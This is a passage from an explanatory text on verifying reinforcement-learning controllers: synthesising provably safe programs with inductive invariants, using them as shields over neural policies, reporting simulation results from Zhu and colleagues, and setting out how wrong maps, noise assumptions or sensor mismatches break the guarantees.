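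To prove the program safe, the tool looks for an inductive invariant of the form E ≤ 0. The function E must be positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every start state, and it must never increase from one step to the next. The corridor's invariant p + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9 has this form, with E = p + v(v − 1)/2 − 9.

If the tool finds no such function, it tries again with a smaller region of start states. It continues until several programs, each with its own proof, cover all the start states. The final program checks which region contains the current state and applies the matching formula. The search may never end, because the regions can become arbitrarily small, but it succeeded on all 15 test systems.

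A proof about the program does not apply to the network that the program imitates. Engineers can either discard the network or keep it and use the program as a shield. With a shield, the controller predicts the state that the network's action would lead to, and takes that action if the state lies within the region proved safe. Otherwise, the program chooses the action.

Zhu and colleagues simulated each system 1,000 times, with 5,000 steps per run. The network alone failed at least once on eight of the 15 systems, and the shield prevented all these failures. The table shows six of the eight. Its last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle into a steady state.

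| System | Failed runs, network alone | Interventions by the program | Extra running time | Time to find the program | Steps, network with shield | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6% | 67 s | 7 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% | 1,107 s | 44 | 59 |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 998 s | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 5% | 185 s | 146 | 514 |
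| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 1,217 s | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 618 s | 694 | 1,135 |

The program alone was slower than the shielded network on every system, by a factor of up to 3.5. Discarding the network therefore simplifies the system but reduces performance, while keeping it requires an extra check in every step.

On the oscillator, 74% of interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and the rest interrupted the network unnecessarily. A more flexible function E can reduce unnecessary interventions because it covers more of the safe states, but it can also take longer to find. For the platoon of eight cars, the tool found no suitable E within two hours when it allowed the most flexible form.

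The method can handle disturbances if the user states how large they can be. In a lane-keeping test, for example, the unknown curve of the road counts as a disturbance, and the proof covers every curve within the stated range. The method does not use probabilities, so a disturbance within the range can prevent a proof even if it is extremely rare.

Zhu and colleagues did not test grid systems, where actions are discrete and a formula such as θ₁η + θ₂ω does not directly select an action. Decision trees are a natural substitute. Jain and colleagues trained tree policies to imitate neural policies, and the trees were much faster to verify.

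### Errors that no repair removes

All these repairs rely on the specification. If the map is wrong, training teaches the policy to drive on the wrong map, and the lookahead and the shield check for walls in the wrong places. Suppose the map puts the corridor wall at 10, but it is really at 9. The shield for the corridor without noise lets a vehicle at (6, 2) keep its speed and move to (8, 2). The vehicle then brakes but still hits the wall, even though every calculation behind the shield was correct.

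The proof can also fail because its assumptions about noise are wrong. The shield for od = 2 treats (8, 2) as safe because it assumes that braking always works in cell 8. If braking can fail there, the vehicle can crash. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reduces this risk by covering a range of probabilities, and its method can estimate that range from samples. The guarantee then holds with high confidence, but only if the real probabilities lie within the range.

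The deployed code can also differ from the code in the proof. If the shield numbers the cells from 0 and the vehicle's position sensor numbers them from 1, the controller looks up the permitted actions for the wrong cell at every step. Testing the shield against the model would not reveal this, because the model does not contain the sensor.

Marzari and colleagues list the gap between model and reality as an open problem in the field. Researchers have not even settled whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy in one environment, or to a set of possible environments.

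A partial safeguard is to compare each real step with the outcomes the model allows and stop the vehicle at the first mismatch. This helps only if the vehicle still has room to stop. If braking fails unexpectedly at (8, 2), the vehicle crashes in the same step that first contradicts the model.
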